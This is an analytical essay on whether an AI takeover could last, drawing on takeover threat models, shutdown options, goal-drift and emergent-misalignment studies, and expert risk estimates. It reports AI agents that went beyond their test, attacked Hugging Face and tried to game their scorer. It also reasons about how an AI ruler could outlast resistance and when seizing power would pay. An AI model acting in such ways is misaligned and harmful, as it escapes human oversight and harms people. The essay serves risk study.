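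Sabotage needs fewer people than a strike, and workers can disguise it as incompetence. An AI that relied on unwilling workers would have to check everything they made, and it couldn't punish them too harshly if they were hard to replace. Workers might use this leverage to win concessions. But the AI could use the time it gained to automate their jobs, and then it would no longer need to keep its promises. Workers who foresaw this would do better to strike at once, while the AI still needed them.

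People could resist a takeover only if they knew it was under way. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who was responsible. If an AI gave orders through an ordinary company, workers might help it for years without knowing it.

### Whether an AI could kill everyone

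An AI that did not need people might kill them instead of ruling them. In 2025, Michael Vermeer of RAND led a study of whether AI could kill everyone, and described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change.

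Vermeer and colleagues concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched every warhead in the world. They considered engineered diseases a plausible extinction threat, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the species. Ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction, though a deliberate release of much stronger greenhouse gases could. Overall, they judged that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for an AI to cause human extinction.

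To kill everyone, an AI would need to have that aim, control the necessary physical systems, get human help while concealing what it was doing, and be able to keep going without people. The last requirement matters most here because an AI that killed its workers too early would soon lose its power supply, and any survivors might then recover. The AI would therefore have reason to keep people alive at first and to end its dependence on them.

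The campaign group Existential Risk Observatory objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In 1940 the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, and a country of 9 million surrendered. Once an AI was in control, it could take as long as it liked to kill the rest. This is a good reply to anyone who takes the difficulty of killing everyone as evidence that a takeover would fail. But the Dutch regained their country five years later, when other armies defeated Germany, so a surrender obtained with few deaths doesn't show that control will last.

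### Whether people could shut it down

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what a government might do about a catastrophic AI that had spread around the world. Vermeer told Vox he had noticed that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". He chose three options that the United States could conceivably carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, and worked out what would have to be true for each to succeed.

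- **Electromagnetic pulses.** Nuclear explosions high above the Earth might disable the electronics an AI runs on. Nobody knows how much equipment would survive inside buildings, and other nuclear powers might take the explosions for an attack and retaliate. The pulses could also wreck the power and communications that people needed to survive and fight back.
- **Shutting down the internet.** This might slow the AI's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate. But no one controls the whole network, and a capable AI might find routes that people had overlooked. Banking, public safety and other essential services would suffer badly, and people would have to hunt down the remaining copies without the internet themselves.
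- **Specialized AI tools.** One kind would compete with the rogue AI for computing power, and another would search for copies and delete them. Both are speculative, and people might lose control of them too.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't be a reliable solution, so governments should plan ahead and concentrate on prevention. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and he assumed an AI that could survive without human maintainers. People would therefore have a better chance against an AI that still needs people to maintain it, or one whose computers they can find.

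In another respect his scenario is too favorable to be a guide to life after a takeover, because it leaves the American government in control of its weapons and much of its infrastructure. An AI that had already won would probably have taken these first. Companies are building kill switches to use before a takeover, but Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported in September that researchers didn't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

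### Whether resisters would keep finding weaknesses

An AI and the people it ruled might keep adapting to each other, as predators and prey do. The people would keep looking for gaps in its control, and if the AI never changed, they would eventually find a trick it couldn't handle. It could keep up by changing, but it might then lose the values it was trying to preserve. On this argument, an AI could not permanently keep both its power and its values.

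An AI could probably adapt to human resistance while keeping its goals, just as a chess program can learn new openings and still play to win. Learning might sometimes alter its goals by accident, but it needn't do so every time an AI guard learns to recognize a new kind of forged pass.

A large enough difference in how fast each side adapts could also end the contest. People can invent a new trap or weapon within a few years, while large mammals need many generations to evolve a defence, so few of them are still in a real arms race with humans. Rats have done better, and by 1958 some in Scotland were resistant to warfarin, a poison that had come into use only about a decade earlier. But rats have only survived human control, not overthrown it. People under an AI might similarly go on hiding, stealing and smuggling for centuries without threatening its rule.

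If Chenoweth is right that resistance has succeeded less often since 2010 partly because governments have learned, rulers can get ahead for a time without superior intelligence. Staying ahead for a million years is much harder. Suppose people find ten new weaknesses in an AI's rule each year, and 1 in 1,000 of these lets them overthrow it before it can respond. The AI would have about a 1% chance of being overthrown each year, and so an even chance of lasting 69 years. For it to have an even chance of lasting a million years, no more than about 1 in 14 million of the weaknesses could be fatal.

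That calculation assumes an endless supply of weaknesses. Suppose instead that the AI's defences have 1,000 flaws, and that it permanently fixes each one after people try to exploit it and fail. The AI has a 37% chance of surviving all of them if each flaw gives people a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning, and a 99% chance if each gives them a 1 in 100,000 chance. If it survives, there are no flaws left to exploit. An AI could therefore be safer from its subjects if it stopped redesigning its systems, because it would create fewer new flaws, as long as it kept repairing the old ones.

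The difference in ability between an AI and humans might also stay small for longer than people expect. *Non-Technical Strategies for Confronting a Human-Level AI* describes a hypothetical AI that escapes from its developers because it considers designing its own successor too risky. Until it took that risk, it could make many copies of itself, but none would be much cleverer than the people hunting them.

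## What experiments and incidents with present AI systems show

An AI that ruled through copies of itself would need those copies to keep its goals and work together. Nobody can test this on an AI that holds real power. But researchers have measured how well language models stick to a goal, and in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents unexpectedly cooperated during a test.

### Keeping a goal through a long task

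*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) put four language models in charge of an imaginary investment fund. Each model's *system prompt*, the standing instructions it gets before anything else, set a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model received emails and news articles that favoured profit instead, though none directly told it to change its goal.

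Arike and colleagues measured goal drift as the drop, under pressure, in the share of its budget that a model invested in line with its goal. A fall from 80% to 60% counts as a drift of 0.2, and the maximum is 1. When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for a low-emissions goal and from 0.51 to 0.93 for a profit goal. Telling the model that the stated goal was its "one and only goal" removed nearly all the drift.

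A harder test examined whether an agent would come to treat a means, such as money or power, as its purpose. The models had to pursue profit for a while so they could serve the environment later, then switch back to the environmental goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most reliable of the four models. Its purchases never drifted in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it kept a few of its old shares. The models generally drifted more by keeping old investments than by making bad new ones. Agents like these might similarly stop issuing emergency decrees when a war ended but leave the existing ones in force.

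The drift seems to come mainly from models imitating their own earlier behaviour. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so length alone doesn't explain it. When they filled that phase with examples of the model giving nonsensical replies, drift increased with the number of examples. They call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

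Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, mostly from 2025. They also had these models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Some models came in both a standard version and a "thinking" version, which reasons at length before it acts.

| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 30 quarters of pressure | Every newer model kept its goal |
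| Taking over from GPT-4o mini after it drifted under pressure | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal, while Qwen3 and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift |
| Taking over from GPT-4o mini after a long temporary goal | Only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered within ten quarters |
| A new system prompt with the opposite goal | Qwen3 and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched |

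In a second setting, where the models had to put emergency room patients in order, most of them recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. How easily a model inherits drift therefore depends on the task, and newer models may behave differently.

These results partly support the proposal in *AGI and Lock-in* to keep resetting agents to a tested version, since a reset would erase the record that the agents seem to imitate. But a fresh copy that takes over unfinished work needs to know what has happened so far, and if it reads its predecessor's full record, it may pick up the drift that the reset was meant to remove. A short briefing that restated the goal would probably be safer, though it would leave out some of what the predecessor had learned.

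Menon and colleagues point out that agents that resist drift can also be dangerous. Present models can do less harm by deception because they can't pursue a goal steadily over long periods. Developers have a commercial reason to fix this, since customers want agents that finish long jobs, but the same improvement would make a misaligned AI's agents more reliable.

All the goals in these experiments came from prompts. An AI that seized power would probably act on goals it had acquired in training, which may be more or less stable than goals given in a prompt. Some models have acted to preserve their existing preferences when training could have changed them.

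### Side effects of training a successor

An AI ruler that wanted better agents would have to train them, and training can change more than the trainer intends. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning language models (training finished models further on a narrow set of examples) to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then also gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*.

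The effect varies by question, so a model may give harmful answers to some and ordinary answers to others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a training schedule that would teach a model the narrow task equally well but leave it better behaved elsewhere, and found no strong example. They also found that a model's internal activity while reading a question, recorded before the narrow training, helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

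If an AI ruler trained some of its copies to deceive human rebels, those copies might become more willing to deceive the ruler too. The change could affect only some subjects, so a few test conversations might not reveal it. The ruler might be able to prevent this by training the copies to deceive for reasons they shared with the ruler. In Betley's experiments, the side effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. The ruler could also use measurements like Zhang's to check for this risk before training began.

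A model can also pick up traits from seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025. They told one model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a second model on those numbers, which contained no references to cats. The second model sometimes showed a preference for cats too. The effect appeared reliably in several OpenAI models and was also produced in a small open model. It generally required both models to share a base model.

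Successors trained on data from an AI ruler's own copies might inherit some of its preferences without anyone having to write them down, which could be useful to the ruler. But one corrupted copy could also pass on its fault through data that looked harmless to every inspector. Using an unrelated model to produce the data would reduce this risk, though that model might have different goals.

The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. If that is right, a ruler could avoid the effect by training its successors in another way. The explanation is hard to check for the OpenAI models because the company doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning. The experiment shows that unintended inheritance is possible, but a fondness for cats is much simpler than a set of values for governing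 a planet, so a ruler couldn't rely on the effect to pass on everything it cared about.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents. It intended each agent to work alone, and faults in the test made some tasks impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems.

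Most of the agents that took no part in the attack seem to have missed it rather than refused, so the figures of 700 and 1,200 don't show that the agents were divided about it. Some had stopped running before it began. Of the 533 agents already established on the message board when the attack started, more than 90% quickly joined in.

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. METR found one agent that decided to stay out because the activity was malicious, and another that kept attacking but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did. One agent noted that the attack went beyond what the test intended, but concluded: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

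The agents had no apparent ambition to govern anything. METR examined 100 of them that joined in the busiest hour, and 97 showed interest in learning about or getting access to the program that would score their work. Their aim was to make cheating look like a legitimate solution. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or strengthening the group. These figures are rough, because METR used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to classify the reasoning and didn't have time to check the results in detail. The same model also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack.

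Hundreds of agents acted on the same mistaken belief. They had worked out the right answers to their tasks early on, but concluded from a published paper about the test that the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers. A majority vote probably wouldn't have corrected the error, because about 95% of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model.

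### What the attack suggests about coalitions

The incident is fairly strong evidence that AI agents can form a large coalition quickly, without a human organizer. Within hours of the first message, more than 50 agents were using the board. One agent gave its notes to another that had the same task and more time left, and the second agent then coordinated work by hundreds of others. Agents divided the work and agreed on rules for vetoing one another's plans. When one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

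Some agents also ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, so that others could learn from the results. This fits Carl Shulman's suggestion that copied minds might sacrifice themselves for one another. But many of these agents already believed they would fail, so they had little to lose. At least some agents still put their own tasks first. One set up an experiment to help the group, then removed it minutes before submitting its own work because the risk seemed too high.

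Training may partly explain the agents' cooperation. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain situations, so models trained differently might cooperate less.

The incident is much weaker evidence about whether a coalition would last after winning power, because the agents had almost nothing to divide. An agent that shared a way to cheat could still use it, and one agent's success didn't prevent another's. But if two AI systems were dividing the Earth's land or energy, anything one gained would be lost to the other. When the agents in July did have to share something scarce, such as files that only one of them could safely edit at a time, they sometimes overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to wait. In one case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody answered.

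Nobody knows whether the coalition was stable, because it ended before its members had time to fall out. The attack began early on 11 July. At about 01:30 the next morning, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, including all eleven that METR identified as the most important coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

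The coalition ended partly because people controlled the computers. An AI that had already taken over the world would not have this weakness, but an AI still trying to take over might. There is also slight evidence that a coalition's customs could outlast its members. A later group of agents rediscovered the message board and adopted the first group's signing system, though METR didn't study the later group because it fell outside the agreed dates.

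### Surviving without help

To hold power, an AI would need to keep itself running while people tried to stop it. *RepliBench* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested five leading models on skills they would need to copy themselves and survive without human help. The tasks covered getting money and other resources, taking a copy of a model from its owner, installing it on new computers and keeping it running there.

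The models succeeded at many of the separate tasks, such as renting cloud computers and writing programs that spread by themselves. They struggled to pass companies' customer identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. UK AISI concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving quickly. Its later *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which includes results from the third quarter of 2025, found that several of the skills were still improving, though only in controlled, simplified environments.

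The tests are better at ruling out self-replication than at showing that a model can do it. A model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate by itself, but UK AISI doesn't claim that a model that passed them all could replicate in the real world. It ran the tests in isolation and simulated outside services where it could. Real replication would also require a model to combine the skills without a serious mistake. If that took 20 steps and the model got each one right 90% of the time, it would complete all 20 only about 12% of the time, unless it could notice its mistakes and try again.

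These results are already old. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into a real company's systems, so some of the relevant skills now work outside simplified tests. But those agents ran on computers that OpenAI paid for and maintained. An AI ruler would eventually have to run power stations and replace worn-out chips without human help, which would be much harder than keeping a copy of itself running for a few weeks on rented machines.

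### Why longer runs would not be enough

Even perfect results in experiments like these would be compatible with a substantial failure rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought in 240 runs, but at 95% confidence this rules out only a failure rate above about 1 in 80 per run. If an AI ruler's agent did one such task a day and failed at that rate, it would have about a 50% chance of failing within two months.

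Researchers could measure some risks much better without waiting decades. For example, they could let a small model train a successor, let that successor train another, and compare their goals after many generations. To be 95% confident that the risk of failing to pass on the goals was below 1% per redesign, they would need about 300 redesigns in a row without a failure. This would still show only how small models pass on goals that researchers gave them. An AI capable of ruling the world might be better at preserving its values, or its values might be harder to preserve.

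Even a very long series of such runs would leave out other causes of instability. The models in the investment test didn't retrain themselves during the task, so their goals couldn't change through the kind of learning that might affect an AI over a century. They also had no successors to choose, no territory to divide and no reason to protect their goals from future versions of themselves. The Hugging Face agents were trying to pass a test, and the part of their activity that METR studied lasted less than a week. No experiment on systems that aren't trying to govern can measure how often an AI government would lose control of its own agents over fifty years.

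## What experts have estimated

Researchers have had to estimate the risk of permanent disempowerment by judgment because there are no measurements of how AI governments behave. Carlsmith made the most detailed attempt in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He split the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps were true.

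| Step | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| 1. People can affordably build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build versions that won't seek power in unintended ways than versions that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some of these systems seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
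| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

### Where permanence enters Carlsmith's estimate

The full wording of step 5 is that the power-seeking will "scale (in aggregate) to the point of permanently disempowering ~all of humanity". "In aggregate" means that many competing AI systems could jointly cause this. Carlsmith compares the result to the position of chimpanzees, who have no say in how the world is run even though no single human rules it. Step 5 could therefore be true even if no single AI kept control, as long as humans never regained it.

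But step 5 combines losing control with never regaining it. An answer of 40% could mean a 40% chance of losing control with no chance of recovery, or an 80% chance of losing control with a 50% chance of recovery. Carlsmith explains his figure only in terms of the loss. He points out that $1 trillion of damage is only about six Hurricane Katrinas, so the world might still respond effectively at that stage, though he thinks its prospects would look dire.

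Step 6 is that "this disempowerment will constitute an existential catastrophe". Since step 5 already includes permanence, step 6 is about whether a future without human control would be much worse than the futures people could otherwise have reached. Carlsmith says he hasn't "thought about this one very much". He doubts one reason for optimism, that all sufficiently intelligent minds would come to share the same good values, because an AI programmed to lose at chess wouldn't start trying to win as it got smarter. Other reasons for optimism are that the AI systems might have happy lives of their own or partly share human values.

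### What his reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy, the funder where Carlsmith worked, asked people to review his draft and give their own probabilities. He published twelve of their responses in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Reviewer | Step 5 | Step 6 | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nate Soares | 95% for steps 4 to 6 together | – | Over 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 95% | 98% | 65% |
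| Eli Lifland | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Christian Tarsney | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 75% | No figure | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | Far below 1% | Far below 0.1% | Below 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

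The median estimate for step 5 was 50%, a little above Carlsmith's own. Everyone who estimated step 6 separately put it at 50% or more, except the second anonymous reviewer, who may have misread the step. Thorstad and Kokotajlo both put it at 98%, although their overall estimates differ by a factor of more than three million.

The most pessimistic reviewers expected people to respond badly to early disasters. Kokotajlo saw many ways the world might get no suitable warning. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares called Carlsmith's 5% estimate much too low. He thought only a narrow range of AI systems would be capable enough to do enormous damage but still weak enough for people to stop.

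Thorstad was sceptical that disempowerment would be permanent, but his total is so low mainly because he gave step 3, the difficulty of building safe systems, a probability of 0.1%. If he had accepted Carlsmith's 40% for step 5, his total would still have been only about 0.002%.

Like Hanson, Aschenbrenner (2021) argued in *Alignment report reviewer questions* that competition would keep a misaligned AI in check. Other AI systems could defend against its hacking, and a government could intercept its chip shipments or fire missiles at its data centres. Carlsmith replied that an AI might need little computing power once trained, and that humans could lose out even if AI systems kept one another in check. In his example, several powerful AI systems each try to maximize clicks on a different website. None can defeat the others, but humans can't compete with any of them.

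They also disagreed about whether many AI systems would fail in the same way. Aschenbrenner found it implausible that different systems would all deceive people and work together, especially if they served opposing armies. Carlsmith thought that if nobody knew how to align advanced AI, everyone building it would build misaligned systems, whether or not the systems cooperated. The agents' cooperation in the Hugging Face attack is some evidence against Aschenbrenner's view, but nearly all of them were copies of one model, so it is weak evidence about whether rival armies' systems would cooperate.

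This dispute is almost entirely about whether humans would lose control at all. Aschenbrenner's 20% for step 5 mostly reflects his confidence that people would stop the AI early, so it is weak evidence that he would expect them to recover after a completed takeover. His 50% for step 6 reflects his view that AI systems that escaped correction would probably be only subtly misaligned, and might even have better values than humans.

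The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, to estimate the probability of each of Carlsmith's steps. Multiplying their median answers gives about a 10% chance of a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 and about a 0.5% chance of full disempowerment. That implies roughly 5% for step 5, an eighth of Carlsmith's figure.

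### What AI researchers have told AI Impacts

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed many more people. Its *FAQ* on its methods lists surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2023 survey. It had responses from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted.

The survey asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Different respondents saw different versions of the question, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives these results:

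| Cause of the outcome | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause this outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice the median for AI advances in general. The wording of the question seems to have affected the answers, perhaps because it brought a particular danger to mind.

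The larger problem for anyone interested in permanence is that the question combines several outcomes. Three researchers with very different expectations could all answer 5%:

| Researcher | AI causes extinction | AI takes over and humans survive | Chance that such a takeover is permanent | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0% | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| B | 0% | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| C | 5% | 0% | – | 5% |

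One researcher might think a takeover is as likely as not but expect people to recover from it. Another might doubt that a takeover will happen but expect one to be permanent if it did. A third might be thinking of terrorists who use AI to design a disease, in which case no AI would hold power. A low answer could therefore reflect doubt about takeover or about permanence, and the survey doesn't show which.

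Neither Carlsmith nor AI Impacts asked how likely humans would be to recover after a takeover. A survey could ask researchers to suppose that AI systems had taken control and humans had survived, then estimate the chance that humans would regain control within 100 years and within 1,000. Comparing the two answers would show how researchers expected the yearly chance of recovery to change over time. If that chance were constant, someone who answered 50% for 100 years should answer 99.9% for 1,000. Someone who answered 50% and then 55% would expect humans to recover early or probably not at all.

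### MacAskill's estimate

MacAskill gives a broader estimate in Forethought's essay on persistence. He expects the variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century. In other words, he expects it to be considerably clearer by 2100 how well the long-run future will go.

Suppose the future will be either excellent or worthless, with equal odds today. If the variance fell by a third by 2100, a well-informed observer could then be about 79% confident which was coming. MacAskill doesn't claim that the future will be settled by then.

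He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI, including a worldwide human dictatorship, institutions that AI systems enforce on behalf of people, and the first division of territory in space. Extinction and AI disempowerment together would therefore account for less than half of the one-third fall, or under a sixth of the present variance.

This can't be converted into a probability of permanent AI rule. If the future would be worthless after a takeover and excellent without one, a 10% chance of takeover would produce as much variance in the future's value as a 90% chance. MacAskill also points out that an AI civilization would probably keep growing after disempowering or killing humanity, so how bad a takeover would be depends on how that civilization compares with a human one.

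The essay includes MacAskill's estimate that, if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there would be a more than 50% chance of another species rebuilding civilization while the Earth remained habitable. That estimate is for extinction in general. After an AI takeover, a new species would also have to overcome any AI that was still running.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

There has never been an AI takeover, so none of these probabilities measures how often takeovers become permanent. A weather forecaster can check whether it rained on about 40% of the days given a 40% chance of rain, but nobody can check Carlsmith's 40% this way. Even the superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that were resolved within a few years.

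Permanence is especially hard to test. The instructions at the start of Aschenbrenner's review explain a probability as a preference between bets. For example, people think an event is less than 10% likely if they would rather win $10,000 when a ten-sided die lands on a chosen face than when the event happens. No one could collect on a bet that AI rule would be permanent, because it might still end after any number of years. Someone who bet against permanence could win if humans recovered.

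The estimates are also unstable. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his six steps, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He adds that the people he discusses AI risk with most are heavily selected for being worried about it. The reviewers aren't a random sample either, and their judgments aren't fully independent, since they had all read the same report. The median of their totals is just under 3%, but the average is about 17%.

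Splitting an argument into many steps may lower the overall estimate, because people hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100%. Garfinkel's own figures multiplied to 0.4%, when he had expected something closer to 2%. Kokotajlo's multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%, partly for this reason. Adding a separate step for permanence could make the bias worse. A commenter on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* notes that adding ten irrelevant steps, each given a 99% probability, would cut any estimate by about a tenth.

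The separate steps still help show where people disagree. Kokotajlo's figures multiply to about 84 times Aschenbrenner's total. Step 5 accounts for the most of that gap, a factor of almost five, followed by step 1, the chance that people can build such systems by 2070, with a factor of three. Progress in AI since 2021 has made step 1 look more likely and should have narrowed that part of the gap. It has done much less to settle step 5, for which both men gave a single figure covering both losing control and never regaining it, so we can't tell from their numbers whether they disagree about recovery.

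## How the length of rule affects the decision to seize power

An AI that expected to lose power quickly might decide that a takeover wasn't worth attempting. The expected length of its rule could therefore affect how likely a takeover is, as well as how much harm it would do. How much it affects the likelihood depends mainly on how far ahead the AI looks and what it could gain by cooperating with people instead.

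### Takeover compared with the alternatives

Carlsmith set out the choice in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). He assumes an AI that makes plans, cares about outcomes in the world and weighs its options fairly rationally. It compares its favourite takeover plan with its best peaceful option, and five things decide the result:

- how much it likes the peaceful option
- how much it values the world it would control after a successful takeover
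- how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing
- how likely it thinks success is
- how much it dislikes the outcome of a failed attempt

The length of an AI's rule affects how much control of the world is worth to it, because most planners value a thousand years of control more than ten. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith revised the framework and defined success as getting and maintaining power, so an AI that ruled for ten years and then fell might count as having failed. Duration can be treated as part of either the value of success or its probability, as long as a short reign isn't counted as both less valuable and less likely to succeed.

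Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk avoids most of these complications by assuming that an AI could take over very easily and by many different routes. Such an AI needn't worry about failure and can choose a route it doesn't mind, so even a slight preference for ruling is enough to motivate a takeover. He cites Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make one paper clip and takes over the world to keep checking that the clip exists. The AI would find this plan much less attractive if there were a 1% chance that someone would shut it down and destroy the clip. Even a very easy takeover might not appeal to an AI that expected to lose power soon afterwards and had a good alternative.

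In a comment on the 2024 post, Matthew Barnett argues that an AI could do very well without seizing power. It could sell its labour, grow rich within the law and buy a "gargantuan number of paperclips". Conquest would waste resources on fighting and give other AI systems a reason to resist, and if it failed, people could shut the AI down. Barnett therefore thinks that an AI might reject a takeover even if it would probably succeed. The drawbacks he lists all come from the attempt to seize power. The risk of losing power later strengthens his argument, but only if an AI's property would be safer than its rule.

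### A model of the choice

Suppose that controlling the world is worth 1 unit a year to an AI. An attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the AI then rules until it falls, at a constant hazard rate of *h* a year. Failure is worth nothing. If the AI cooperates, it gets a secure share worth *s* a year forever. It discounts the future at a rate of *r* a year, which means that it cares less about benefits the later they arrive. The attempt is then worth

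$$p\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}e^{-ht}\,dt = \frac{p}{r+h}$$

Cooperation is worth *s*/*r*, so seizing power pays if

$$p > \frac{s(r+h)}{r} = s\left(1+\frac{h}{r}\right)$$

The AI's risk of losing power matters only relative to its discount rate. If the two are equal, the AI needs twice the chance of success to make seizing power worthwhile that it would need if its rule were permanent.

The table gives the lowest chance of success at which seizing power would tempt an AI whose share from cooperating is worth 5% as much as total control. The AI values benefits 35 years away half as much as immediate ones if its discount rate is 2% a year, and benefits about 6,900 years away half as much if the rate is 0.01%.

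| Expected length of rule | Chance of success needed at 2% | Chance of success needed at 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years on average | 30% | Over 100% |
| 220 years on average | 6% | Over 100% |
| 1,000 years on average | 5% | 55% |
| 10,000 years on average | 5% | 10% |
| Permanent | 5% | 5% |
| 10% chance of being permanent, otherwise 220 years on average | 6% | 42% |

An impatient AI can be tempted to seize power even if its rule would be temporary. At a discount rate of 2%, ruling for as long as the average ancient empire lasted is almost as attractive as ruling permanently, and even ten years of rule would justify an attempt with a 30% chance of success.

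A patient AI, with a discount rate of 0.01% a year, would turn down the 220-year reign even if success were certain. It values a permanent 5% share as much as 500 years of total control, and the reign at only about 215 years. A 10% chance of permanence changes its decision by adding the equivalent of 1,000 years. The length of a temporary reign matters much less. If the average were 10 years instead of 220, the AI would need a 50% chance of success instead of 42%. With an average of 220 years and a chance of permanence below about 3%, it would not seize power even if success were certain.

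Evidence that rulers usually fall within a few centuries would therefore deter a patient AI only if it also made permanence look very unlikely. The historical record is too small to show that permanence is very unlikely. An AI that found the escape velocity argument convincing might put its chance of permanence well above 10%.

The relevant *h* also depends on what the AI wants. An AI that wants to rule personally would count the risk that any successor replaces it, while one that cares about the state of the world would count only the risk that those in power no longer share its goals.

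### How patient an AI might be

Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build AI systems that plan over unlimited periods. Many useful tasks are short, and even a fairly long one, such as helping a company grow, might cover only the next five years. But an AI could acquire longer-term goals by accident. For example, one trained to avoid harm might interpret that to include harm in the distant future.

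Extreme impatience in an AI would protect people only if a takeover were slow. An AI that cared only about the next five years would place no value on holding power after that. If it could take over at once, it would need a 5% chance of success to make an attempt at permanent rule worthwhile, and about 6% if its rule would last ten years on average. If the takeover took four years and brought no benefits until then, the AI would need about 25% for either length of rule. If the takeover took five years, no attempt would be worthwhile.

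Patience also affects when an AI would act. Suppose that two AI systems each have a 50% chance of success, that waiting ten years would raise the chance of permanent rule from 10% to 20%, and that rule that isn't permanent would last 220 years on average. Waiting is then worth 82% more than acting now to the AI with a 0.01% discount rate, but 14% less to the one with a 2% rate, counting the share each would receive while waiting. Early attempts would therefore tend to come from AI systems that care little whether their rule is short, or that can't wait.

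### If cooperation isn't secure

The model assumes that the AI keeps its peaceful share forever, which is doubtful. If it would lose the share at a rate of *k* a year, the condition becomes

$$p > \frac{s(r+h)}{r+k}$$

If the share and the reign are equally likely to end in any given year, *h* and *k* cancel out, and the AI needs only a 5% chance of success however long it expects to rule.

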